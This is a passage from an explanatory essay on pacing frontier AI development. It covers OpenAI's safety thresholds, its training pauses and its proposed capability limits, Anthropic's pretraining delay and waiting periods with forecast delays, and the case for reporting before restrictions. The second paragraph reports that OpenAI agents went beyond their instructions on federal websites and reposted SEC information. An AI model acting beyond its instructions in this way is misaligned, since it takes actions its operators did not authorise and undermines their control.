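OpenAI spent money on safeguards because of the threshold, so the threshold had an effect. This is weaker evidence that a threshold would keep a model off the market, because OpenAI itself decided that Astra had reached the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient, while revising the rules.

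OpenAI's pauses came after incidents. It halted development in July after the breach of Hugging Face, and paused training of its latest models in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the second pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but gave no date.

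Days after the second pause began, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines closer to default-deny. A company would need structured documents showing how it was managing the risks before it continued a frontier training run that used reinforcement learning. OpenAI presents the guidelines as a first version, and full safety cases, the detailed arguments used in industries such as aviation, as a goal.

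### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

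OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word or part of a word in a test text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to what actually came next:

```
perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)
```

If a model gives the right word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10. If it gives the right word a probability of one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower is better. A company can calculate this number easily, but someone still has to decide which value is too dangerous.

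Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't include a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. The proposal suggests that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. So far it only outlines this condition and sets no date, and the companies have not agreed who could change it.

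### How much time do Anthropic's delays buy?

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive announced two delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable.

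Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. That would settle all three questions. The wait would apply to a new model with significantly greater abilities, its end date would be set by when training ends, and the agency could only move that date later.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much each measure would delay two milestones. The figures are medians from its model of AI progress, given by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

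| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay adds 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, and thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks. A shorter wait that applies to every new model can delay them more, because each wait slows work on the next model.

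In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are no longer than this because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results agree fairly well with Lifland's, but both come from the group's model and would share its errors.

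Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and assumes that superhuman AI might be six generations of Claude away. Six such waits would delay it by at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

The training delay is also hard to check from outside. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose the company if that were true. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the question if their remit covers it.

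### Should reporting come first?

One argument for starting with reports is that nobody yet knows how to enforce a good limit. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately and asks the US government to support building them. OpenAI's proposal, for example, has a way to measure models but no number for the first limit. Reading several years of incident reports should also make regulators better at spotting a weak safety plan.

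The argument against staging is that AI changes faster than the rules take effect. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's last high-risk rules will apply in 2028. By the end of a reporting stage, companies could have stopped using the models that the regulator spent it learning about.

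How long a reporting stage should last depends on how fast the harm from AI grows, as an invented example shows. Suppose a restriction imposed now would wrongly prevent useful work worth 100 units a year, and each year of reporting lets regulators reduce that loss by 30%. Without the restriction, AI now causes expected harm of 20 units a year, all of which the restriction would prevent. If the harm doubles every year, the restriction becomes worthwhile after about 18 months. If it doubles every six months, the restriction becomes worthwhile after about 11 months. A two-year reporting stage would be too long in both cases, but would do much more net harm in the second. Lawmakers have to choose the length of the stage before they know how fast the harm will grow.

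The example leaves out irreversible harm, the main concern of people who want restrictions now. Lifland and colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. They accept that, given the state of risk assessment, officials would have to make disputed judgements about which models to block, but they prefer this to letting companies decide. Amodei supports a government power to block models but considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both sides want better evidence about the risks but disagree about what companies should be allowed to do in the meantime.

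### Who can change a law?

An administrator can enforce a policy and return it to logging mode the next day. Lawmakers need a majority to introduce or remove a restriction, and companies can lobby them before the vote and go to court if they lose. This makes a legal restriction harder to introduce, but also harder to remove quietly. Parliament and the Council had to vote in public to postpone the high-risk rules, while Anthropic could withdraw its promise by publishing a new version of its own policy.

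Laws also differ from security controls because elections can change them. Trump had campaigned on revoking Biden's order, so its end was deliberate rather than an oversight by officials. Voters may want fewer or later restrictions on AI, and a government that postpones a law for that reason has made a political decision that other voters can try to reverse.
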